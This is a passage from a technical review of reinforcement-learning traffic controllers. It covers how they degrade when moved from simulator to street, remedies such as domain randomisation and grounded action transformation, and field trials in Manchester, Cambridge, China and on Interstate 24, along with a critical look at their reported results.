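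Prediction made PRLight competitive again with the crude fixed-time plan. With a 20-second delay, its travel times were shorter on eight of the ten networks. Hangzhou's single intersection was one of the exceptions, and neither method helped much there.

Delay also hurts conventional controllers that respond to current traffic. Under max-pressure control in Tempe, average travel time was about 150 seconds with no delay and 567 seconds with a 20-second delay. An engineer could therefore use similar predictions without RL.

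### Restricted phase changes

The researchers tested the controllers on the four American networks under the rules that restrict phase changes at the signals there. The controllers had trained without those rules. When a controller selected a forbidden change, the signal held its current phase.

Under one set of rules at the intersection in Tempe, the deep Q-learning controller made 255 forbidden requests in an hour, and average travel time rose from 143 to 1,007 seconds. The strictest rules, which permitted only one successor to each phase, added 55 to 62 seconds on all four networks, while looser rules that forbade about 43% of changes added anywhere from 38 to 1,759 seconds.

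Training the controller under a different random set of phase rules in every episode reduced the median loss from 61 to about 38 seconds. Adding a shield, which replaced each forbidden request with the controller's highest-rated permitted one, reduced it to about 28 seconds. With the shield, the signal switched to a phase that the controller rated nearly as highly, instead of holding the current one.

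The shield usually helped, but not always. On the network of 16 signals in Tempe, under the rules with the most varied left-turn order, it raised the loss from 72 to 136 seconds. In one test with PressLight in Bullhead City, the loss with a different remedy was 32 seconds without a shield and 448 seconds with one. Engineers should test the policy together with the shield they intend to install.

A city can also avoid most of this gap by putting its own phase rules in the training simulator, as Kwesiga and colleagues did with their mask.

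### Domain randomisation

Training under random phase rules is an example of domain randomisation, which varies the simulator so that the controller can't depend on one version of it. For driver behaviour, it works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for the simulated vehicles. In Sim2Signal, these include the time drivers keep between themselves and the car ahead (0.5 to 5 seconds) and their acceleration (0.1 to 7 m/s²).
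2. The controller trains on an hour of this traffic.
3. The program draws new values for the next episode, and the controller goes on training the same policy.

The method needs no data from the street, but the policy has to work reasonably well in hundreds of different worlds, including some that are nothing like the one where it will operate.

Reconstruction is a more specific approach to faulty detectors. The simulator has both the true readings and the corrupted ones, so a neural network can learn to estimate the true readings from the corrupted ones. The controller then uses these estimates. If a detector reports 13 vehicles when there are really 8, the network may give a lower estimate because the readings from other lanes make 13 unlikely.

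The table shows how much travel time the deep Q-learning controller lost in three cases chosen to illustrate the range of results. The noise levels are the standard deviations of the errors the researchers added to the readings.

| Mismatch | No remedy (s) | Domain randomisation (s) | Reconstruction (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, one signal, noise of 10 | 1,331 | 17 | 33 |
| Hangzhou, 16 signals, noise of 3 | 124 | 420 | 38 |
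| Tempe, one signal, each detector 50% likely to fail | 12 | 342 | 125 |

Domain randomisation prevented gridlock in Bullhead City but more than tripled the loss in Hangzhou. Reconstruction was more dependable and had the lowest median loss of all the remedies for detector problems, including four methods that compressed the readings into a form meant to be insensitive to the faults.

In the third case, the controller worked well without any remedy, and all six remedies made it perform worse. Reconstruction may work poorly here because a detector stuck at zero gives the same reading as an empty lane. A city that added one of these remedies as a precaution could have made its controller worse.

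Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that methods which estimate what has changed usually recover more of the lost performance than those which try to make the controller insensitive to change. Their results for delay and detector noise support this well, but the evidence on driver behaviour is weaker. One method used data from the "real" simulator to estimate how its vehicles drove, then trained the controller on vehicles with those settings. It recovered about as much as domain randomisation, which used no such data.

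### Grounded action transformation

Grounded action transformation (GAT), a method from robotics, also uses data from the street, but it doesn't estimate reaction times or braking rates. It changes the actions that the simulator carries out until their effects resemble those on the street. It uses two models. The forward model $f$ learns from street data how traffic there responds to each action. The inverse model $h$ learns from simulator data which action produces a given change in the simulator. During training, each decision takes four steps:

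1. The policy picks an action $a$ for the simulated traffic state $s$.
2. The forward model predicts the state that this action would lead to on the street.
3. The inverse model finds the action that would lead to that state in the simulator.
4. The simulator carries out this "grounded" action, and the policy learns from the result as if its own choice had caused it.

The grounded action is therefore

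$$\hat a = h\big(s,\, f(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose 12 vehicles are queued on the north-south road, and 10 seconds of green clears five of them in the simulator but only three in snow. The policy picks north-south green. The forward model predicts nine vehicles will remain, and the inverse model looks for a simulator action that also leaves nine. The policy then learns that a green clears fewer vehicles in snow. The match may be rough, since a signal has only a handful of phases and possibly none leaves exactly nine.

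An inaccurate forward model makes training worse because the simulator then imitates the real street incorrectly. *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (2023) addresses this with UGAT, a version of grounded action transformation that also estimates the model's uncertainty about the current state and action. If the uncertainty is too high, UGAT rejects the grounded action and the simulator carries out the original one.

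In Sim2Signal, GAT without this check recovered almost none of the loss from changed driving, while UGAT, which includes it, recovered about as much as the other methods. On the Cologne network with three signals, the deep Q-learning controller lost 113 seconds in rain without a remedy, 220 with GAT and 106 with UGAT.

### Several signals in rain and snow

GAT becomes harder to use when signals affect one another. The queue at one intersection depends partly on how many vehicles its neighbours release, so a forward model that leaves out those neighbours will often be wrong. A single model for the whole network would include these effects, but it would have far more to learn. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called JL-GAT, in which each signal has its own forward and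 inverse models that also receive the traffic states and actions of nearby signals.

The program calculates a replacement for one signal's action as if the neighbours' actions will stay the same. If it replaces a neighbour's action at the same time, both calculations are wrong, and the error can spread through the network. The researchers tried two solutions. With three signals in a row, the program could replace the outer two signals' actions in one round of training and the middle signal's in the next. Or it could replace each signal's action at random, with a probability of one divided by the number of signals.

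The controllers were trained in CityFlow and tested in SUMO, where vehicles accelerated more slowly and braked less strongly to represent bad weather. The table shows average travel times in seconds. The JL-GAT results are for its random version.

| | 3 signals, rain | 3 signals, snow | 16 signals, rain | 16 signals, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in its training simulator | 121 | 121 | 327 | 327 |
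| Same policy in bad weather | 310 | 473 | 486 | 593 |
| GAT, one model pair for the network | 298 | 473 | 486 | 593 |
| GAT, separate models for each signal | 277 | 463 | 477 | 573 |
| JL-GAT | 263 | 456 | 467 | 566 |

JL-GAT had the shortest travel times in all four bad-weather tests, but most of the gap remained. With three signals, it closed 25% of the gap in rain and 5% in snow. With 16 signals, it closed 12% in rain and 10% in snow. The rest may be largely unavoidable because vehicles in these tests accelerate so slowly. In snow, they accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and take about 28 seconds to reach 50 km/h, compared with 7 seconds in the training simulator.

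The selection method also favours all three versions of GAT. Turnau and colleagues ran each version six times, picked the training round with the shortest travel time in the bad-weather simulator from each run, and averaged the six results, but they chose the untreated policy by its performance in the training simulator. Even with this advantage, the single model pair for 16 signals never improved on the untreated policy.

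Travel time depended heavily on how many actions the program replaced. With three signals in rain, it was 261 seconds when the program replaced 20% of actions and 298 seconds when it replaced 80%. Adding an uncertainty check to the alternating version cut travel time by another 2 or 3 seconds, which is less than the variation between runs.

Sim2Signal tested JL-GAT on other networks, again with mixed results. On the Cologne network where plain GAT nearly doubled the loss from rain, JL-GAT reduced it from 113 to 87 seconds. But JL-GAT increased the loss from 54 to 73 seconds for PressLight on the seven-signal network in Ingolstadt.

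### When the city has a different goal

To test the reward gap, Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers on their usual rewards and then scored them on objectives that gave weight to emissions, fairness between approaches, or near misses. These controllers consistently scored worse than ones trained directly on the new objectives in SUMO.

Only one of three remedies improved on the original policy overall. It first runs several short test policies, each trained for a single goal, and uses their scores to work out how much weight the city gives to each goal. It then retrains the controller in the simulator with those weights. It can't score worse than the original policy, because it keeps that policy as an option. The other two remedies lack this protection and typically did worse than the original policy.

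A controller can also score better while becoming more dangerous if its objective leaves out safety. In Tempe, the successful remedy improved the deep Q-learning controller's score on an objective that combined queues, delay and waiting. Average travel time barely changed, from 151.2 to 150.9 seconds, but the number of vehicles that came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the one in front rose from 255 to 454 per hour.

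The researchers also had to correct one of their objectives. Their first fairness score compared how many vehicles each approach had served. Gridlock therefore scored as almost perfectly fair, because no vehicles were getting through from any approach. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting.

### One run in a second simulator

These experiments measure how sensitive RL controllers are to particular mismatches, but not how large the gap would be at a real intersection. SUMO's drivers are simulated too, and Sim2Signal includes no pedestrians or lane closures. It also tests the four gaps separately, while a real street could have late actions, a broken detector and rain at the same time.

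Each figure in Sim2Signal comes from a single run, so its results for broken detectors rest on one random draw of which detectors fail and can't show the typical effect. On four of the ten networks, the time lost under the deep Q-learning controller was the same whether each detector had a 5% or a 20% chance of failing, presumably because the same detectors failed in both runs. On the three-signal network in Cologne, the time lost was 77 seconds at 5% and 14 seconds at 20%, so which detectors failed seems to have mattered more than how many.

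The broad findings are more reliable than the individual figures. After the best remedy for each case was applied, the two controllers' remaining losses were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases. The same methods worked best with both controllers for delay, phase restrictions and detector problems.

### The live hours behind some remedies

Some remedies require the live experiments that simulators were supposed to replace. In Sim2Signal, GAT and the method that estimates driver behaviour each run 100 one-hour episodes in the "real" environment while the policy is still adapting. On a street, at one peak hour per weekday, that would take 20 weeks under an imperfect controller.

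The first of those hours could be very bad, because an adapting controller would start from the untreated policy. In the snow setting in Tempe, the untreated deep Q-learning controller got 423 vehicles through in an hour, compared with about 1,650 for the adapted versions. The controller would also need snowy hours to learn from, and snow is rare in Tempe. Even a city with a few snowy rush hours each winter might take decades to collect 100 of them. The remedy for the reward gap has a similar drawback, since real drivers wait while each of its test policies pursues one goal and neglects the rest.

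The reported results also depend on choosing among policies after testing them. For most remedies, Al Rafi and colleagues averaged the five best of up to 100 evaluations in the "real" simulator, a rule they call deliberately generous. To find its five best policies this way, a city would also have to run the bad ones on its drivers.

Domain randomisation and the delay predictors avoid most of this because they train entirely in simulation. GAT could avoid some of it, since Turnau and colleagues allow the forward model to learn from data collected in advance. But records from a fixed-time signal contain only one plan, so they would probably help as little here as they did with pretraining in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

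## What happened when trained controllers ran real roads?

RL controllers have controlled real traffic signals since 2020 and real freeway speed limits since 2024. Their developers generally trained them in simulators first and limited what they could do on the road. Most reported results are good, but they come mainly from the developers. How much the controllers improve traffic also seems to depend heavily on how well the old system was working.

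### The claim that nobody had deployed one

Traffic Technology Today reported in November 2020 that VivaCity, a British company that makes camera sensors for traffic, had put an AI signal controller into operation in Greater Manchester early that year. The company later explained that the controller had learned by RL. Chen and colleagues were therefore mistaken when they wrote in 2022 that nobody had ever deployed an RL signal controller. Jiang and colleagues repeated the mistake in July 2024 and added that nobody had yet proved RL could control a real signal at all.

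VivaCity presented its work at trade conferences and in the trade press, which may be why academic researchers missed it. Others were still claiming to be first in 2025. In *FuzzyLight*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) said they believed theirs was the first such system in real cities. The University of Toronto's *CivMin researchers win 2025 Excellence in R&D Award from ITS Canada* describes a planned trial in Toronto as the first of its kind worldwide.

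Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote more accurately in *Traffic-R1* that field deployment remains rare. Kwesiga and colleagues argued in 2026 that RL signal control still wasn't ready for the field, partly because researchers had tested it too little under changing traffic, and a handful of trials doesn't contradict their view.

### Greater Manchester

VivaCity worked with Transport for Greater Manchester on an AI traffic signal controller, which it described in 2021 in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. The system's cameras distinguish nine types of road user. VivaCity used past camera data to calibrate a microscopic simulator and trained the controller there. On the street, the controller applies what it learned to live camera data to choose its actions. VivaCity described learning only in the simulator, so the policy was presumably frozen on the road.

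VivaCity started the trial in early 2020 and expanded it in stages. By that September, the trial covered three neighbouring junctions in Salford, and by 2021 a single controller ran five junctions on a busy orbital route. Staff had to watch the early versions constantly. VivaCity then added alerts for system faults and poor performance, and let the controller run unwatched at one junction from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. in a test comparing it with another form of control.

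In simulation, the controller cut average waiting time by 45% across six junctions, compared with vehicle actuation (the British term for actuated control) or a variant called System D. In early results from the street, journeys on key routes were 30% shorter. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government digital programme, reports a figure of 23% for one Salford junction in 2021.

The 45% and the 23 to 30% can't be compared to measure a sim-to-real gap, because the first is a cut in waiting time and the second is a cut in journey time, which includes driving. If half of a two-minute trip is waiting, a 45% cut in waiting saves 27 seconds and makes the journey 22.5% shorter. If two thirds of the trip is waiting, the journey is 30% shorter. The controller could therefore have done as well on the street as in the simulator. It could also have done worse, because the junctions and probably the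 baselines were different.

The street figures are also weak evidence on their own. Highways News gives neither the number of days measured nor a margin of error for the 30% figure, which VivaCity called an early result. The figure covers only key routes, which a controller can speed up by making drivers on side roads wait longer.

The improvement from a trained controller also depends on the condition of the system it replaces. VivaCity itself says that SCOOT's performance often degrades over time, by up to 30%, and that many authorities can't afford to recalibrate it. A city whose SCOOT system has degraded that far might get much of the same improvement by recalibrating it.

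### Cambridge and a recalibrated MOVA

A later trial in Cambridge, approved by the Greater Cambridge Partnership in December 2020, compared VivaCity's controller with a stronger baseline, a recently recalibrated version of MOVA. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, the two produced similar journey times for motor traffic, so the trial did not repeat the large savings reported from Salford.

The Cambridge result gives a city with well-maintained MOVA little reason to expect shorter queues from the controller tested there. But one trial can't show that RL never beats a well-maintained conventional system, and Kwesiga and colleagues' controller did beat an optimised actuated signal, though only in simulation.

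The pilot's partners also reported that the cameras detected pedestrians and cyclists better than conventional equipment, which makes it easier to give them priority. VivaCity used the trial to improve a feature that releases cyclists before other traffic, and to let engineers choose between a fixed and a variable order of phases. Connecting Cambridgeshire calls the benefits for walking and cycling significant but doesn't quantify them.

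Outside evaluators assessed the Cambridge trial. VivaCity's summary of their findings highlights the sensors, which were as accurate as wire loops by day and night and gave richer data about how people used the road. The summary contains no figures for delay or journey time, so the claim that the controller matched MOVA comes from the company and its public partners. It is more credible than most such claims because it is less flattering than the company would have liked.

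### FuzzyLight in two Chinese cities

Li, Wang and colleagues installed FuzzyLight at 22 intersections, four in one city and 18 in another. They don't name the cities, but they thank the police of Lanzhou and Qingyang, in northwestern China, for their support. The system makes each decision as follows:

1. Radar and cameras measure how far each waiting vehicle is from the stop line, and the program removes errors that crept in during transmission.
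2. A fixed rule gives the next green to the phase with the most waiting vehicles.
3. A neural network trained by RL produces a number between 0 and 1, which sets the length of the green.
4. The program adds a small random amount for exploration and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum.

The length of the green is

$$t = \text{clip}\big(h \times t_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon,\; t_{\min},\; t_{\max}\big)$$

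where $h$ is the network's output, $t_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference duration, and $\varepsilon$ is the random amount. With the researchers' reference duration of 40 seconds, an output of 0.6 gives 24 seconds. In their listed settings, the random amount typically changes this by only a few seconds. A 3-second yellow and a 2-second all-red follow every green.

The minimum green is supposed to be the time a pedestrian needs to cross, but the listed setting is 1 second, which presumably applies only to the simulations.

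The researchers ran the system for three months and compared it with one month of timings set by experts. The table shows the changes they reported.

| | Peak hours | Other daytime hours | Remaining hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles served, first city | +36% | +22% | +3% |
| Vehicles served, second city | +24% | +37% | +5% |
| Stops, first city | −46% | −11% | −48% |
| Stops, second city | −38% | −4% | −50% |

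The headline claim of a 48% improvement in traffic efficiency matches the drop in stops in the first city during off-peak hours, when congestion is lightest.

The increases in vehicles served are hard to credit to the signals alone, because a signal can't serve vehicles that don't arrive. The second city's 37% increase would raise the flow on an approach from, for example, 500 vehicles an hour to 685. If those extra drivers had been waiting under the old timings, the queue would have grown by 185 vehicles an hour. After six hours it would have held 1,110 vehicles and been more than 8 km long, on roads of 400 or 800 metres. Many of the extra vehicles must have come from other routes, or traffic must have been heavier in the later months.

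It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from RL. The authorities allowed a comparison only with the existing timings, so the street trial couldn't separate the effect of RL from that of the simple rule that picks the phase. In the researchers' simulations, letting the network set the length of the green improved average travel time by only about 3.7% over a version that used the same rule with fixed greens.

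A refined version of max-pressure control, which involves no learning, also performed about as well as FuzzyLight when the sensor data contained no errors. In one simulation of Jinan, average travel time was 428 seconds under a fixed-time plan, 254.5 under FuzzyLight and 253.6 under max-pressure. The cities could probably have got most of the benefit without RL, by making their signals respond to queues.

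### Traffic-R1 and its human reviewers

Traffic-R1 is a language model with 3 billion parameters that Zou and colleagues trained by RL in two stages. In the first, it earned a reward for choosing the signal phase that human experts had approved in each of 3,000 traffic situations. In the second, it controlled a grid of 16 intersections in the CityFlow simulator and earned rewards for shorter queues and waits.

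The model then went into service at ten intersections in the business district of a large Chinese city, where it affects over 55,000 drivers a day. Regulations and safety requirements normally keep it from controlling the lights directly. Instead, another program forecasts the next day's traffic from the previous 30 days, and Traffic-R1 writes a timing plan, which human experts review before use. The plan must include a pedestrian phase in the morning and evening peaks. The model can change signals in real time only during incidents, under supervision.

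The researchers compared this arrangement with manual control by operators, alternating between them weekly for six weeks and counting only weekday evening peaks. This design is better than FuzzyLight's because a gradual change in traffic would affect both methods about equally.

| | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Longest queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
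| Operators' daily work | over 2 hours | over half an hour | about −75% |

The conference version of *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the result more cautiously, saying that average queues fell by more than 5% and the workload fell by half.

Each three-week period contains about 15 weekday evenings. If queues vary by 10% from day to day, as delay did in the earlier example, chance would typically produce a difference of about 4% between the two averages. So the fall in the average queue is probably real, but the fall in the longest queue could easily be due to chance.

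The trial is good evidence that experts can use an RL-trained model to write decent timing plans in less time. It doesn't show what would happen if the model controlled the lights by itself.

### Staged rollout on Interstate 24

The best-documented deployment controls speed limits rather than traffic signals. Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, carries about 160,000 vehicles a day and has regular stop-and-go traffic in the morning. Electronic signs over the road, about half a mile apart, can lower the speed limit to warn drivers of a queue ahead. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an RL policy came to run 67 of these signs along 17 miles.

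Every 30 seconds, the policy sets each sign's limit to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, based on the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit at the next sign ahead. All the signs use the same policy. The reward favours high limits when traffic flows freely and a gradual slowdown before a queue.

The team moved from simulator to road in five steps:

1. They trained eight signs on a simulated seven-mile stretch in TransModeler, with a busy on-ramp to create a queue. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs.
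2. They tested the policy on a simulated copy of the 17-mile westbound road with 34 signs, and varied the bottlenecks and the share of obedient drivers.
3. They added an action mask and three safety guards.
4. From January to 8 March 2024, they fed the policy live data from the road without letting it change the signs. They adjusted the system until they were satisfied with its choices.
5. On 8 March 2024, they let it control the signs.

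*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained in simulation, not on the road. It reports that the simulated and real data differed measurably, but that the policy was robust to the difference.

Software updates go through a similar process. A new version runs on live data for about a month without controlling anything, then must pass a checklist of tests with the state's traffic management software. The team had released 16 versions this way by December 2024.

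Running a policy without giving it control, as in step 4, can reveal broken data feeds and strange choices before they affect anyone, but it can't show how drivers would respond. This limitation would be more serious for a traffic signal. Suppose the policy would give north-south traffic a green but the existing controller doesn't. The north-south queue keeps growing, so the policy bases its next decision on a queue it would already have cleared. After a few such disagreements, its choices reveal little about how it would run the intersection.

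### The safety guards

The mask prevents a sign from showing a limit more than 10 mph above the next sign ahead, as national rules require. Drivers may therefore see 70, 60 and 50 in turn, but not 70, 50 and 30. Three guards then correct the policy's output:

- The speed-matching guard keeps the extreme limits close to the actual speed of traffic. If the policy picks 30 while traffic is moving at 33 mph, the guard rounds the traffic speed up and shows 40. It makes a similar correction when the policy picks 70 in dense traffic.
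- The maximum-limit guard lowers the posted limit wherever the road's legal maximum is below 70. Operators can also set a lower maximum, for example around roadworks.
- The debounce guard removes a single high limit between two lower ones. It would change 30, 60 and 50 to 30, 50 and 50.

The traffic management software then checks the limits again before posting them.

These guards also restrict what RL can achieve. In theory, a controller could post unusually low speed limits far upstream to dissolve a traffic wave. The traffic management centre ruled this out because it wanted limits that staff could easily explain to drivers.

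### The 98% figure

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that the policy ran the signs up to 98% of the time without the guards changing its decisions. The table shows the share of the 34 million decisions made between March and September 2024 that the guards left unchanged.

| Signs counted | Westbound, all day | Westbound, peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
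| Only signs with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

The 98% applies only to signs with the standard maximum. Six signs in each direction have a lower maximum, but the policy was trained as if all signs were the same. In light traffic it repeatedly chooses 70 for those six, and the guard corrects it. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to judge the policy's decisions in traffic, since a cap on the limit is easy to automate.

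The peak-hour figures are more informative, because for most of the day the right choice is 70 mph, which takes no skill to pick. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed 13.5% of the decisions even at standard signs. The table also counts masked choices as the policy's own, so it doesn't show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

### Warnings and crashes

The researchers compared the policy's warnings with those of the rule-based program that had run the signs before, using detailed camera data from four miles of the road on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The old program received the same sensor data but no longer controlled the signs. When drivers were about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph, the RL policy had posted the 30 mph limit in 88.6% of cases, against 74.4% for the old program. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% for the RL policy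 and 1.7% for the old program.

The cameras made a large difference to this result. When the researchers scored the RL policy using the same coarse radar data it uses to make decisions, it appeared to succeed 98.0% of the time. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so some brief slowdowns are missing from the data used for both control and evaluation. A city that evaluates a signal using only the signal's own detectors could overestimate its performance in the same way.

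The policy also responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, while the old program took just over two minutes and a report took more than nine to reach the traffic centre's database. Some staff there began to treat unusual speed limits as a sign that something had happened.

The evidence on crashes is much weaker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with crashes in the year after. They grouped the crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit or, for crashes in the earlier year, would have shown one.

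| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Normal limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The researchers state that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%. They seem to have added the 14% fall to the 12% rise, assuming that crashes under reduced limits would otherwise have risen as well. The usual adjustment is to divide one ratio by the other, which gives 24%. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%.

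The 14% fall could also be due to chance. It amounts to about 31 fewer crashes over the year, and random variation alone would often produce a difference of 20. The fall in secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, is too large to dismiss as chance.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of RL. The year before had no variable limits, and in the year after, the old rule-based program ran the signs for almost nine months and RL for only about three and a half. The figures are preliminary evidence that variable speed limits help, but they don't show that RL makes them safer.

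### How the deployments compare

The table sets the five deployments side by side.

| Deployment | Training | Learning on the road | Compared with | Main result on the road | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VivaCity, Greater Manchester | Calibrated simulator | Apparently none | Existing control | Journeys 23% to 30% shorter | Company and a public partner |
| VivaCity, Cambridge | Presumably the same | Apparently none | Recalibrated MOVA | Similar journey times | Company and public partners |
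| FuzzyLight | CityFlow, possibly also the street | Unclear | Expert timings | Stops down 4% to 50% | Developers |
| Traffic-R1 | Expert answers, then CityFlow | None described | Manual control | Average queue down 9.3% | Developers |
| Interstate 24 | TransModeler | None | Rule-based program | Correct warnings up from 74.4% to 88.6% | Developers |

Among the signal trials, the one with the strongest baseline showed the smallest improvement. A trial in California also suggests that large savings don't depend on RL. Since August 2025, a controller at a busy intersection in San Anselmo has run up to ten traffic simulations a second and picked the best timing from a list of permitted plans. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30% less time spent in traffic. It does not describe the method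 as RL, and SCOOT is not RL either.

### Trials that might have let a signal explore

The oldest plan for a traffic signal that learns on the street comes from Ontario. Baher Abdulhai proposed such signals in 2003 and later developed a system called MARLIN with Samah El-Tantawy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning For Integrated Network (MARLIN) of Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (El-Tantawy and Abdulhai, 2014) describes the system as self-learning and lists field testing in Burlington as part of the project. The results it presents all come from simulation, where travel times on two groups of Burlington intersections were 8% to 25% shorter than under the existing signals.

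The team also connected MARLIN to a physical signal controller and had it manage simulated traffic at one Burlington intersection. *Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation* describes this as an essential step before field use.

MARLIN's successor, eMARLIN-T, was due to start field trials at four Toronto intersections in June 2025. The University of Toronto reports 30% less delay than under the city's fine-tuned actuated signals, but this figure also comes from simulations run before the trial. The university describes a single policy that reacts to live traffic at all hours. A policy that no longer learns could do that too, so it is unclear from this description whether the signals were meant to keep learning.

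FuzzyLight may have come closest to exploring on a real street. Its algorithm adds random variation to the green times and updates the network as new data arrive. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the part setting green times still needs some interaction with its environment. They checked in simulation that the system performed well from the start of training, and used that result to guide the deployment. However, they don't state whether the installed controllers had finished learning or whether the random variation stayed on.

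If the signals did explore, they would have varied each green by only a few seconds within its limits. They could not try phases at random, because a fixed rule chose the phase. Abdulhai and colleagues had asked for this kind of exploration. The three months of street results would already include any delay the exploration caused.
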